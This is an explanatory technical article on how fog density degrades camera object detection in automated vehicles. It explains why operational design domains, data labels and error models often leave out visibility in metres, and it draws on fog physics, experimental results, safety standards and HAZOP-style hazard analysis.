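# Operational design domain coverage for camera perception in fog, and how omitted input features are found

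## What is an operational design domain, and what is an input feature?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system should work, including the roads, speeds, light and weather. The maker of an automated vehicle writes these conditions down, tests the vehicle against them and seeks approval for them. Many automated vehicles rely on cameras, and the software that finds cars and pedestrians in camera images works much less well in some conditions, such as fog. If the maker lists fog but nobody records how dense it was in the test images, the test team can test every listed condition without learning that the vehicle misses pedestrians in fog above a certain density. Coverage is the share of the listed conditions, or of their combinations, for which engineers have tests or data, so a condition missing from the list doesn't lower it.

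In *AI for Safety*, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023) trained a readable model to estimate where a perception system goes wrong. By elimination, they identified fog density as a property their model needed but lacked. They called it an unknown unknown, a relevant condition that analysts do not know they have missed.

### The stated conditions and the real ones

The car industry mostly takes its definition of the ODD from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation, which defines it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a system that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads. Another is a vehicle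 confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Anyone can check the speed limit, but someone still has to decide whether a thin morning mist counts as "fair weather".

ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on hazards that occur without a malfunction, uses nearly the same definition. A note adds that "designed" means "specified" (ISO, 2022). An ODD therefore describes the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate, and the vehicle can still perform badly in them.

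A vehicle can meet conditions outside its operational design domain (ODD). ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft standard on how to write an ODD, defines the target operational domain as the conditions a vehicle may meet where its operator deploys it, and the current operational domain as the conditions it is meeting now. BSI (2023), the British standards body, reproduces the published definition of the target domain, with a note that it may contain conditions outside the ODD. ISO's draft states that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain. It therefore proposes an objective boundary for the ODD and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

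For fog, that remedy depends on whether the vehicle can tell how dense the fog is. *J3016* allows some leeway because weather can change quickly, so a brief change need not count as leaving the ODD. SAE's example is a stretch of faded lane lines, which the system handles by other means until the lines reappear. A fog bank across a motorway is arguably similar, except that the driving system has to judge how long and how thick the bank is. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that some actor has to keep an automated vehicle from operating outside its ODD, and by default that actor is the driving system itself.

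### What a camera object detector does

A camera object detector is usually a neural network, which is software that engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming rule by rule. It takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. Other software then discards the boxes whose score is below a threshold.

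Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a pedestrian scores 0.9 in clear air but 0.4 in fog. The detector would draw no box around the pedestrian in fog, which is a missed object, or false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would restore the box, but it might also add one around a shadow that the detector has scored as a person. That would be a false detection, or false positive, which can also be dangerous. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

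In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn against treating a low confidence score as a reliable sign that a network can't see well. They note that networks are typically poorly calibrated, meaning that their scores do not match how often they are right. The match gets worse on inputs unlike the training data.

### Three descriptions of one foggy street

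Picture a city street at dusk, in fog. A pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, 40 metres ahead of the camera.

The detector receives this scene as pixels. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, each from 0 to 255, and a detector that works from single images has no other input. People describe the scene in words: urban street, dusk, fog, one pedestrian, 40 metres away, legs hidden by a bumper. Each of these properties is an input feature. (In *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the ISO counterpart of *J3016*, "feature" instead means a driving function such as automated parking.) The distribution of the training data is a third description, of how often scenes and images of this kind occur among the examples from which the detector learned. Fog might appear in 2% of the training images and be thin in nearly all of them.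 The street would then match every feature on the list, but the training data would contain almost nothing like it.

Abrecht and colleagues formalize the distinction using *W* for the set of properties of the world that people have named, *X* for the images and *Y* for the correct labels. The ODD corresponds to a distribution over *W*, which describes how often each weather condition, road type or kind of traffic occurs. The camera produces a distribution over *X* and *Y* given *W*, so many different images are possible even when every property in *W* is fixed. Developers have only a finite sample from that distribution, which they divide into training and test sets. The sample may differ systematically from what the camera will encounter on the road.

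Images that share the same input features can still differ widely. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish about a million kinds of scene, whereas the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits. Nearly all of those images are noise, but there are still too many realistic ones for a person to list.

The tag "fog" applies to the foggy street whether visibility is 60 metres or 400. Visibility here is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, so the denser fog removes about 86% of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera, and the thinner fog about 26%. Adding visibility to the list of features distinguishes these two images, but it does not specify whether the fog is even or patchy, whether an oncoming car lights it from behind, whether the pedestrian's coat is grey, or whether there are drops on the windscreen. Each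 new feature narrows the range of possible images but never reduces it to one. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that determining the full set of relevant properties is practically impossible.

Most of the details the list leaves unspecified are probably harmless. Abrecht and colleagues propose using the ODD to guide data collection and relying on recordings from varied real-world situations to supply the unlisted details at random. This works well for coats, because a month of recording in any city captures thousands of them. It seems to work much less well for fog density, because fog is uncommon in many places and a drive on one foggy morning may produce ten thousand images at about the same density. An unlisted feature becomes dangerous when it changes the detector's errors and has hardly varied in the data.

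### From fog to a collision

A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog even when its hardware is sound and its code runs as written. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), while the older ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, such as ISO's example of an uncommon road sign that nobody included. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Fog can expose both if the specification sets no minimum visibility at which the detector must work and the detector was trained on too little dense fog.

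ISO describes the path to harm as a chain:

1. A triggering condition occurs in the scene.
2. It activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the system, here the detector.
3. The element produces a wrong or missing output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency.
4. That output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as a failure to brake.

In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) work through this chain for a missed object. They describe the triggering condition as the object together with whatever else in the scene contributes to the miss, such as adverse weather or an unusual appearance. On the example street, the triggering condition is the pedestrian and the fog together. Whether harm follows depends on the rest of the scene, since a failure to brake hurts nobody on an empty road.

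They also add time, which the standard's basic model lacks. A single miss is rarely dangerous, because the vehicle can compensate by braking harder a moment later. On the example street, a vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop with firm braking. If the detector processes ten images a second, the vehicle travels 1.4 of the 40 metres during one miss. During two seconds of unbroken misses it travels 28, and the remaining 12 are too few to stop in. Fog can cause such a run of misses because it persists from one image to the next.

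### Known or unknown, hazardous or not

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether developers know about the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. Fog scenarios can fall into any of the four.

In a light haze with a visibility of 800 metres, for example, the detector picks out pedestrians well beyond the stopping distance in the team's tests, so this fog is known and not hazardous. At a visibility of 50 metres, the detector often misses pedestrians in the same tests, so that fog is known and hazardous. The team can then lower the speed, add a radar, or exclude such fog from the ODD.

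Suppose that the detector already begins to fail when visibility drops to 150 metres. The team has plenty of images tagged "fog", but most show thin fog, and the average result is good. Nobody has recorded visibility, so nobody has checked the results at 150 metres separately. That scenario is unknown and hazardous. The team knows that fog is bad for cameras, but not that fog of this density affects this detector. The remaining area, unknown and not hazardous, contains fog that nobody has thought about but that the detector handles, such as fog tinted green by a pharmacy sign.

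Analysis and testing move scenarios from the unknown areas to the known ones, and changes to the system or its limits make hazardous scenarios harmless. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises SOTIF work as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after release, since some unknown hazardous scenarios will appear only on the road. How to find them before release is less settled. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) observes that the standard gives a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

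### Three places from which a feature can be missing

"The team missed fog density" can mean three different things, and each calls for a different repair.

| Where the feature is missing | What this looks like for fog density | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD | The written conditions set no limit on visibility | Nobody plans tests at particular densities, and the vehicle has no boundary to respect |
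| The data labels | Images carry the tag "fog", or no weather tag at all | Nobody can sort the images by density, and a good average hides the bad cases |
| The model used to analyse errors | The model receives distance and occlusion, but no visibility value | The model blames other features for the misses caused by fog, or leaves them unexplained |

Engineers use the ODD to design test environments and to judge whether a data set is broad enough. Hawkins therefore warns in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, that a condition left out of the ODD may be left out of the whole safety assurance process. Failing to mention a condition is different from excluding it. An ODD that rules out visibility below 200 metres excludes dense fog, but one that lists only "fog" includes it, because under ISO's draft rules a broad condition includes all its defined sub-conditions,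 even those not mentioned.

The Fraunhofer result belongs in the last row of the table. Kurzidem and colleagues found that fog density was missing from the model they used to analyse errors. This doesn't mean that any manufacturer left fog out of an ODD, or that the detector's training data contained no fog.

The three gaps can occur separately. An ODD may set a visibility limit of 200 metres while the image labels record only "fog" or "no fog", and labels may record visibility to the metre while the analyst leaves that column out of the error model. The error model depends on the labels more than the labels depend on it, because an analyst can't give the model a value that nobody measured or estimated. Fixing one gap also doesn't fix the others. A team that adds a visibility limit to its ODD still has to estimate visibility for each old image that lacks a value.

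## What does fog do to a camera image and to object detection?

Fog hides objects by lowering their contrast. The amount of contrast lost depends mainly on the visibility and the distance to the object. Koschmieder's law, a formula about a century old, describes this relationship, and most recent experiments on detectors in fog use it to add fog to clear images.

### The standard fog model

Fog consists of water droplets, which scatter light. Light travelling from a pedestrian to the camera loses a fixed fraction of its strength with every metre, because droplets deflect some of it out of the line of sight. The droplets also deflect daylight into the line of sight, and this added light, called airlight, makes fog look white or grey.

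Write β for the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. Over a very short stretch dx, the light L coming from the pedestrian loses βL dx and gains βA dx, where A is the brightness of the airlight. Both terms have the same coefficient because a view into nothing but fog looks equally bright however far it extends, so once L equals A the loss and the gain must cancel. Adding up these changes over a distance d gives Koschmieder's law:

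observed light = scene light × exp(−βd) + airlight × (1 − exp(−βd))

The factor exp(−βd) is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. It falls from nearly 1 for near objects to nearly 0 for distant ones, whose pixels show only fog. The same β works for all colours because fog droplets scatter red, green and blue light about equally. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, averaged the airlight in more than 2,000 real daytime images of fog and found it to be nearly neutral grey.

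Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the sky behind it 200, the same as the airlight. In clear air the contrast between them is 160. Subtracting the airlight from both sides of the formula shows that fog multiplies this contrast by the transmission, exp(−βd). At a distance equal to the visibility V, 5% of the contrast is left, so exp(−βV) = 0.05 and V = ln(20)/β, which is roughly 3/β.

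If the visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 per metre. At 50 m the coat keeps 22% of its contrast and differs from the background by 36. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 m during a one-second reaction time and another 77 m while braking at 5 m/s², so it needs about 105 m to stop. For the car to stop in time, its detector would have to pick out the pedestrian at 105 m, where the coat keeps 4% of its contrast and differs from the background by 7.

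Software can stretch the remaining contrast back to its old range, but this also amplifies the camera sensor's random noise. In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was denser.

### Why "fog: yes or no" is too coarse

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 m, and road engineers define it as visibility below 400 m, according to Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*. The rows of this table are calculated from Koschmieder's law, and all of them would be tagged "fog" under the meteorological definition.

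| Visibility | β per metre | Contrast left at 20 m | At 50 m | At 105 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.005 | 90% | 78% | 59% |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 82% | 61% | 35% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 67% | 37% | 12% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

Differences in visibility affect how fast a vehicle may drive. With the reaction time and braking used above, a detector that needs 20% of an object's contrast would allow about 128 km/h at a visibility of 300 m, 67 km/h at 100 m and 44 km/h at 50 m. Real detectors have no such sharp threshold, but even this rough calculation needs a visibility distance, which a yes-or-no fog tag doesn't provide.

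The effect of distance also depends on fog density, because the two enter the formula only as the product βd. A pedestrian 25 m away in fog with a visibility of 50 m has the same contrast as one 50 m away when the visibility is 100 m. Segonne and Duthon found a similar effect in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, where pedestrians crossed in front of a camera at about 9.5 m and 18 m. Distance made no difference to the detection scores in clear air, but in fog the scores were clearly worse at 18 m. In an error model without visibility, distance would therefore appear to matter a lot in some images and hardly at all in others.

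### How much detection suffers

To measure the effect of density on its own, researchers need the same scene in clear air and in fog of known density. The older data sets each supply part of this. Foggy Cityscapes (2018) uses Koschmieder's law to add fog to street photographs, at visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m, but it has only camera images and its densest fog is fairly thin. Seeing Through Fog (2020) contains recordings from about 10,000 km of driving in natural fog and snow, but the researchers could not choose the fog's density or photograph the same moment without fog.

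For *FogDrive* (2026), Panwar, Varshney and Patil used the driving simulator CARLA to produce 666 scenes of 20 seconds each. Every scene has one clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, and the vehicles are in identical positions in all four. They trained YOLOv8, a common detector, on clear images and tested it on 7,188 images at each density. They compared it with detectors trained on foggy images, and with the same clear-trained detector run on foggy images after software had removed the fog.

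The scores below are mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Fog removed first (dark channel prior) | Trained on fog of this density |
|---|---|---|---|
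| Clear air | 0.692 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

In this experiment, the detector trained on clear images lost 19% of its score in the thinnest fog and 61% in the densest. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles, the error that leads to a failure to brake. The detector found 62% of the vehicles in clear air and 25% in the densest fog, while the share of its boxes that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%.

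Training on foggy images recovered nearly all the detection performance lost to fog, and at a visibility of 100 m the fog-trained detector beat the clear-air result. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog of this density hides distracting backgrounds but leaves all the labelled vehicles visible, since they labelled none beyond 100 m. At a visibility of 50 m, fog also hides some of the labelled vehicles.

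There are two reasons to be careful with the fog-trained scores. Panwar and colleagues trained a separate detector for each fog density and tested it at that density, so a vehicle using them would have to estimate visibility while driving to choose the right one. The simulated images may also be too clean. At a visibility of 50 m, a vehicle 80 m away keeps less than 1% of its contrast, or about one step on a 256-level brightness scale. A network can learn to use such a faint difference if the formula reproduces it perfectly, but the noise of a real camera would probably hide it.

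Removing the fog from the images before detection recovered about half of the loss at 165 m and 40% at 50 m. The method in the table, the dark channel prior, dates from 2009 and involves no training. Panwar and colleagues also tried a modern neural network trained on pairs of clear and foggy FogDrive images. Its output resembled the clear originals far more closely, but the detector did no better on it, so an image that looks restored to a person may still lack information that the detector uses.

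They also added radar, which fog barely affects, to a system that already combined camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The score rose by about 0.01 at every fog density, with the smallest gain in the densest fog. The radar covered only the area ahead, which held 43% of the labelled vehicles, so the experiment may understate its value. But the version with radar seems to have had more training rounds, which could explain part of the gain.

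FogDrive has no labelled pedestrians, and all its images come from a simulator. Two other teams added computed fog to real photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from Waymo's vehicles. Mohamed and Huang found that a detector trained on clear images lost 21% of its overall score at a visibility of 150 m, close to the 19% loss in FogDrive at 165 m. Its score for pedestrians fell by 22%, from 0.349 to 0.274, and training on foggy images brought it back to 0.337.

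Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, tested detection in much denser fog. They trained five versions of the detector YOLOv12, one on clear images and one at each of four fog densities, and tested all five at every density. This table shows how many objects the version trained on clear images found within 100 m.

| β per metre | Approximate visibility | Share of objects found |
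|---|---|---|
| Clear air | – | 36% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 28% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 20% |
| 0.09 | 33 m | 12% |
| 0.12 | 25 m | 8% |

At the highest density, the version trained for it found 23% of objects and the version trained at β = 0.09 found 25%, so training and test density don't have to match exactly. Training on fog also made detection worse in clear air, where the version trained on the densest fog found only 22% of objects. Training on a mixture of densities may be a better compromise. Mohamed and Huang trained one detector at a fixed visibility of 150 m and another on visibilities from 50 to 300 m. The two scored the same at 150 m, and the mixed version was slightly better both in clear air and across the whole range of fog.

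These teams also use words like "moderate" for different densities. Chaar and Weidl call a β of 0.03 "light fog", while Panwar and colleagues call the same density "moderate". Xie and colleagues, who follow a Chinese national standard, call fog with a visibility of 150 m "dense", whereas the "medium" fog in Segonne and Duthon's chamber had a visibility of 23 m. A label with three grades of fog improves on a yes-or-no label only if it comes with a visibility in metres.

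### How fog compares with other weather

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST tried to find out which conditions, including fog, affect perception most. They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in the CARLA simulator. They combined three settings each of cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction with four degrees of occlusion, for a total of 972 scenarios. Five detectors looked for the sign, and their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m.

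Among the weather settings, fog density and the sun's height had the greatest effect. YOLOv8's confidence varied most when the fog was dense and the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, so darkness and fog appear to be worse together.

Occlusion could matter more than either. In one scenario, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign at night in moderate fog and rain, and the average confidence reached 0.75 only when the car was 11 to 12 m from the sign. With the same kind of occlusion in dry, clear daylight, the car still had to come within about 13.5 m. The ambulance alone made detection too late, and darkness, fog and rain shortened the distance by only about two more metres.

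The simulator's fog settings were 0%, 33% and 67%, and Vassilev and colleagues don't state the visibility at each setting. A team can use the ranking to decide what to test, but not to determine the visibility at which detection comes too late.

### Where simulated fog differs from real fog

Koschmieder's law is usually applied with a single β for the whole scene, but real fog drifts in banks. Suppose visibility is 200 m in the first 50 m of road and 50 m in the next 50 m. An instrument on the car would measure a visibility of 200 m, which implies that an object 100 m away keeps 22% of its contrast. The denser bank reduces that to about 2%. Some simulations add patches by varying β at random across the image, and others calculate how light spreads through uneven fog. *Generation of Synthetic Non-Homogeneous Fog by Discretized Radiative Transfer Equation* takes the second approach, which needs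 a lot of memory and computing time.

Light sources are harder to reproduce because the formula has a single airlight, which suits an overcast day. At night, headlights and street lamps each produce their own glow, and a car's high beams light up the fog directly in front of its camera. Xie and colleagues list the single airlight among the formula's main defects, along with its omission of light that bounces off the surroundings into the fog. They instead use path tracing, which simulates the routes of many individual light rays. To check it, they photographed a colour chart in a dark glass chamber 1.5 m long, with lamps at the front. Path tracing matched the way the colours in the photographs changed as the fog thickened, but the standard formula did not.

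Most driving simulators still use simplified fog laws because these run in real time, as *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* notes. In *SWEET*, Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023) compared ray tracing with simple models and found differences in contrast that they expect to strongly affect obstacle detection.

Fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes. The Clermont-Ferrand chamber can produce fog with small droplets, like the fog that forms over cooling ground, or with large ones, like fog that drifts in. According to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the chamber can vary the visibility continuously for both types.

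Koschmieder's law covers only the air between the object and the camera, so it leaves out water on the lens. In the CARLA settings that Vassilev and colleagues used, drops on the camera come only with rain, so the lens is dry in a scenario with fog and no rain. A real camera may collect water in fog, and a drop can blur part of the image even when the object is close.

An image with computed fog also keeps the contents of the clear photograph, which may include sharp shadows that real fog would soften and more traffic than a foggy road usually has. Mohamed and Huang kept every label from the clear images, so an object counts as missed in their tests even when the fog has hidden it completely.

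### How well the results carry over

Segonne and Duthon made the closest comparison. They recorded a hundred people, some carrying objects such as umbrellas and cardboard boxes, walking a set route through the chamber in clear air and again in fog with a visibility of 23 m. They then used Koschmieder's law to add fog to the clear recordings and ran the YOLOv3 detector on both the computed and the real fog. It scored 6% to 13% lower in the computed fog, although their abstract gives 10% as the limit. They suspect that they misjudged the brightness of the airlight.

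A gap of this size is tolerable for many purposes, and here the simulation erred on the cautious side. The gap is also no larger than the effect of a small change in fog density. Visibility in the chamber drifted between 19 and 26 m, and images taken at 19 to 21 m scored up to 15% differently from those at 23 m. But the scene was only 18 m long and the fog was artificial, so the result is weak evidence about a pedestrian at 80 m on an open road.

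Results from real fog are less encouraging. Mohamed and Huang tested their Waymo-trained detectors on 1,140 images from Seeing Through Fog. Training on computed fog gave no advantage in real fog, although it had given a large one in computed fog. The clear-trained detector scored 0.065, the one trained at a single fog density 0.063, and the one trained on mixed densities 0.059. All three scores are so low that something besides fog must have reduced them, probably the change of country and camera. The test therefore doesn't prove that computed fog is useless for training, but it doesn't support the near-complete recovery seen in FogDrive either.

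Training a detector on computed fog before real fog helped a little. A detector trained only on real foggy images scored 0.255. Training first on Mohamed and Huang's computed fog lowered the score slightly at the usual learning rate (how strongly each example changes the network) but raised it to 0.261 at ten times that rate. Training first on an older set of computed fog images, Multifog KITTI, raised it to 0.267. Yet Mohamed and Huang also showed pairs of images from the two methods to 22 people, who judged the newer fog more realistic 93% of the time, so looking real to people is evidently a poor guide to whether computed fog is useful for a detector.

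Simulating fog more accurately in training images may improve detection, but not on every dataset. Xie and colleagues trained a fog-removal network on the same scenes with either path-traced fog or fog from the standard formula, then ran a detector on real foggy images that the network had cleaned. On images from Zurich, path tracing raised the detector's score from 59.7% to 69.7%. On the Seeing Through Fog dataset, the score was 55.3% with either kind of fog.

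This evidence supports using computed fog to show that detection worsens as fog gets denser and to compare detectors under identical conditions. It is too weak to establish the visibility at which a particular detector stops being safe. A team needs real images with measured visibility for that, but *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) notes that real data sets typically don't record visibility. Its experiments therefore use computed fog at 30, 50 and 75 m.

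## How do safety analyses decide which weather conditions to list?

Safety engineers can list weather conditions in two ways. They can take a standard taxonomy, which is an ordered list of operating conditions, and decide which entries apply to their vehicle, or they can ask what could make the vehicle fail and list the conditions they find. With a taxonomy, fog is hard to forget but easy to record as only a yes or no. A failure analysis can lead to a visibility in metres, but only if one of the analysts thinks of fog.

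### Starting from a standard list

BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), also known as PAS 1883, divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic. A system's maker must give wind speed in metres per second and rainfall in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area that the rainfall figure covers, but must grade snowfall by visibility. Snow is light if visibility exceeds 1 km and heavy if it is below 500 m.

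BSI requires only a category for fog. "Mist/fog" is one of five kinds of airborne particulates, alongside sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash, and marine particles. Visibility in metres appears only in a note, which is advisory. BSI is cautious about this measure because visibility describes what people can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. This is a fair objection for radar, but not for cameras, which use visible light.

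*Fog compared with Mist*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's cloud atlas, treats mist as light fog. BSI's single category is therefore also very wide, ranging from mist that hardly affects a camera to fog that hides the next car.

One of BSI's own examples, an off-road trial by the Capri project at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, has no entry for fog. The written definition allows wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light and moderate snow, and driving by day or night, but it doesn't mention particulates. Since moderate snow means a visibility of 500 m or more, the definition sets a minimum visibility for snow but not for fog.

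Whether such an ODD permits fog depends on how people read it. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only the conditions it names, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. The trial vehicles may not drive in fog under the restrictive reading, but they may drive in fog of any density under the permissive one.

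Software can close some of these gaps. Skoglund and colleagues turned ISO's taxonomy into a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Some properties have a default value, such as a lane width of 2.7 m. Others, such as the direction of travel, have none, so an engineer must fill them in to produce a finished ODD. A template could require a value for minimum visibility in the same way.

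BSI withdrew its 2020 taxonomy in March 2025. ISO 34503, the international standard that grew out of it, is stricter about measurement. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the final version of the 2022 draft, has a separate clause on particulates and requires whoever writes the ODD to provide an objective measurement for every attribute. On a plain reading, a maker that lists fog must also state how to measure it, and for a camera the obvious measure is visibility in metres. But makers may ignore attributes they consider irrelevant to their vehicle, and they decide where the boundary lies.

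ISO also allows a boundary to include time, giving the example of an ODD that permits up to two minutes of heavy rain. A maker could handle fog banks similarly, for instance by allowing visibility below 150 m for no more than five seconds.

BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) replaced the old taxonomy with a guide to applying ISO's standard. The guide's consultation page, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, gives detailed examples for wind and rainfall but does not mention fog. FAME's *Particulates* (2025), an entry in a European online taxonomy of automated driving, still listed BSI's five old categories in June 2025, without units.

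ODD writers who use a common file format must still choose a taxonomy of conditions. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and software companies, released OpenODD 1.0 so that different programs can exchange ODDs (ASAM, April 2025). In an earlier concept paper, ASAM explained that the conditions come from an outside taxonomy. No taxonomy can be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the one its writers chose. They must place every condition in that taxonomy either inside or outside the ODD. If the taxonomy lists "fog" with no finer categories, they can complete that entry by answering yes or no.

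OpenLABEL, ASAM's standard for labelling recorded data, is more detailed. ASCS's *ODD*, a technical listing of OpenLABEL's tags, lists a numeric field for visibility in metres for fog, but only yes-or-no fields for dust, pollution and volcanic ash. The visibility field is optional, so a team can follow the format without recording how dense the fog was.

### Starting from what could go wrong

ISO 21448 lists scenario factors for analysts who start from the system, but Adee and colleagues observed that it provides no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions. One such method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team might look at a pipe, combine the guideword "more" with the attribute "pressure", and ask what could cause more pressure and what would follow.

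*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes the general procedure. Analysts divide the system into elements called nodes, each with its own function, and use expert knowledge to choose attributes for each node. They then combine every attribute with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Each combination is only a prompt, and the analysts have to identify possible deviations from what the designers intended themselves.

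CV-HAZOP applies this method to computer vision by following light from its source to the software. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) names five locations along the way: the light sources, the medium that the light crosses, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm. Fog belongs to the medium. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, set out the steps:

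1. Model the vision system.
2. Divide the model into locations.
3. Choose parameters that describe each location, such as the intensity of a light source or the transparency of an object.
4. Define the guidewords.
5. Look for a meaning for each pair of guideword and parameter, then work out its consequences and the hazards that result.

The output is a public checklist of numbered hazards. For example, "more" intensity at a light source means that a directly lit object is overexposed, and "no" reflectance means that a dark object shows neither texture nor shading. Zendel and colleagues extended the checklist to lidar. Five experts identified hazards individually, then discussed them until they had a joint list of 136 entries, each linked to an existing entry for stereo cameras.

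The checklist can also guide a search through recorded data. Zendel and colleagues ran image classifiers over about 41,000 frames from A2D2, a public driving data set from Audi, to find camera images spoiled by overexposure, underexposure or particles in the air. They then checked by hand whether the lidar data from the same moment was also degraded. It was strongly degraded in 181 of the 639 frames flagged for particles, but in only 4 of the 2,691 flagged for overexposure. Many of the particle frames showed spray from wet motorways, but in one example fog blocked most of the lidar's measurements. An analyst who lists fog as a camera hazard therefore can't assume that a lidar will compensate for it.

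### Starting from what the detector reports

CV-HAZOP begins with the physical scene. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) begins with the picture of the world that the perception system passes to the software that makes driving decisions. Its method comes after a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle and works best once the developers have chosen the sensors and the type of machine learning.

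The analysts first break a driving service, such as automated lane keeping, into capabilities, functions and sources of data. They describe each scenario in a short form that covers the road type, the goal, any restrictions such as weather, the actors and the sequence of actions. They then combine each piece of information the vehicle needs with a guideword. They use a table to record the deviation, the hazard, the driving situation, the consequences, the possible causes and the resulting safety requirement.

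Molloy and McDermid adapted the traditional guidewords to perception. "No" means the system misses a relevant part of the scene, and "late" means it identifies an object too late for safe behaviour. Their example of "late" is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test vehicle identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. They added "intermittent" for objects the system finds, loses and finds again, or keeps reclassifying, which also happened in Tempe.

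In one worked example, a camera keeps a car in the centre of its lane. Combining "less" with lane markings describes a system that recognises fewer markings than there are, so on an ordinary main road the car may cross into oncoming traffic. The possible causes include a faulty camera, misinterpreted image data and "environmental factors". Fog is presumably one of those factors, but the lane-centring tables do not name it, and the field for restrictions such as weather on this example's form is empty. This kind of analysis can identify what a missed lane marking could lead to, but someone still has to list the kinds of weather that would hide one.

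### A worked row for fog

The two methods complement each other because CV-HAZOP traces the effects of fog as far as the image, and the York method traces the effects of a detection error as far as the vehicle. In the example street, a car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 40 m ahead. An analyst who applied the guide word "more" to the particles in the air might fill in the following row for fog with a visibility of 50 m. The calculation uses the same contrast threshold (20%), reaction time and braking as the earlier speed estimates.

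| Stage | Entry for "more" particles |
|---|---|
| Image | The pedestrian keeps about 9% of the original contrast at 40 m, and reaches 20% only at 27 m |
| Detector | "Late": it first finds the pedestrian at 27 m |
| Vehicle | It needs 33 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h |
| Requirement | Drive at 50 km/h only if visibility is at least 62 m, slow to 44 km/h at a visibility of 50 m, and estimate visibility while driving |

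A real team would replace the 20% threshold with one based on tests of its own detector. It could not write this requirement from a yes-or-no fog tag.

Other guidewords suggest further conditions of the air. "Part of" might suggest to an analyst a fog bank that covers only the far half of the road, and "other than" might suggest smoke or dust.

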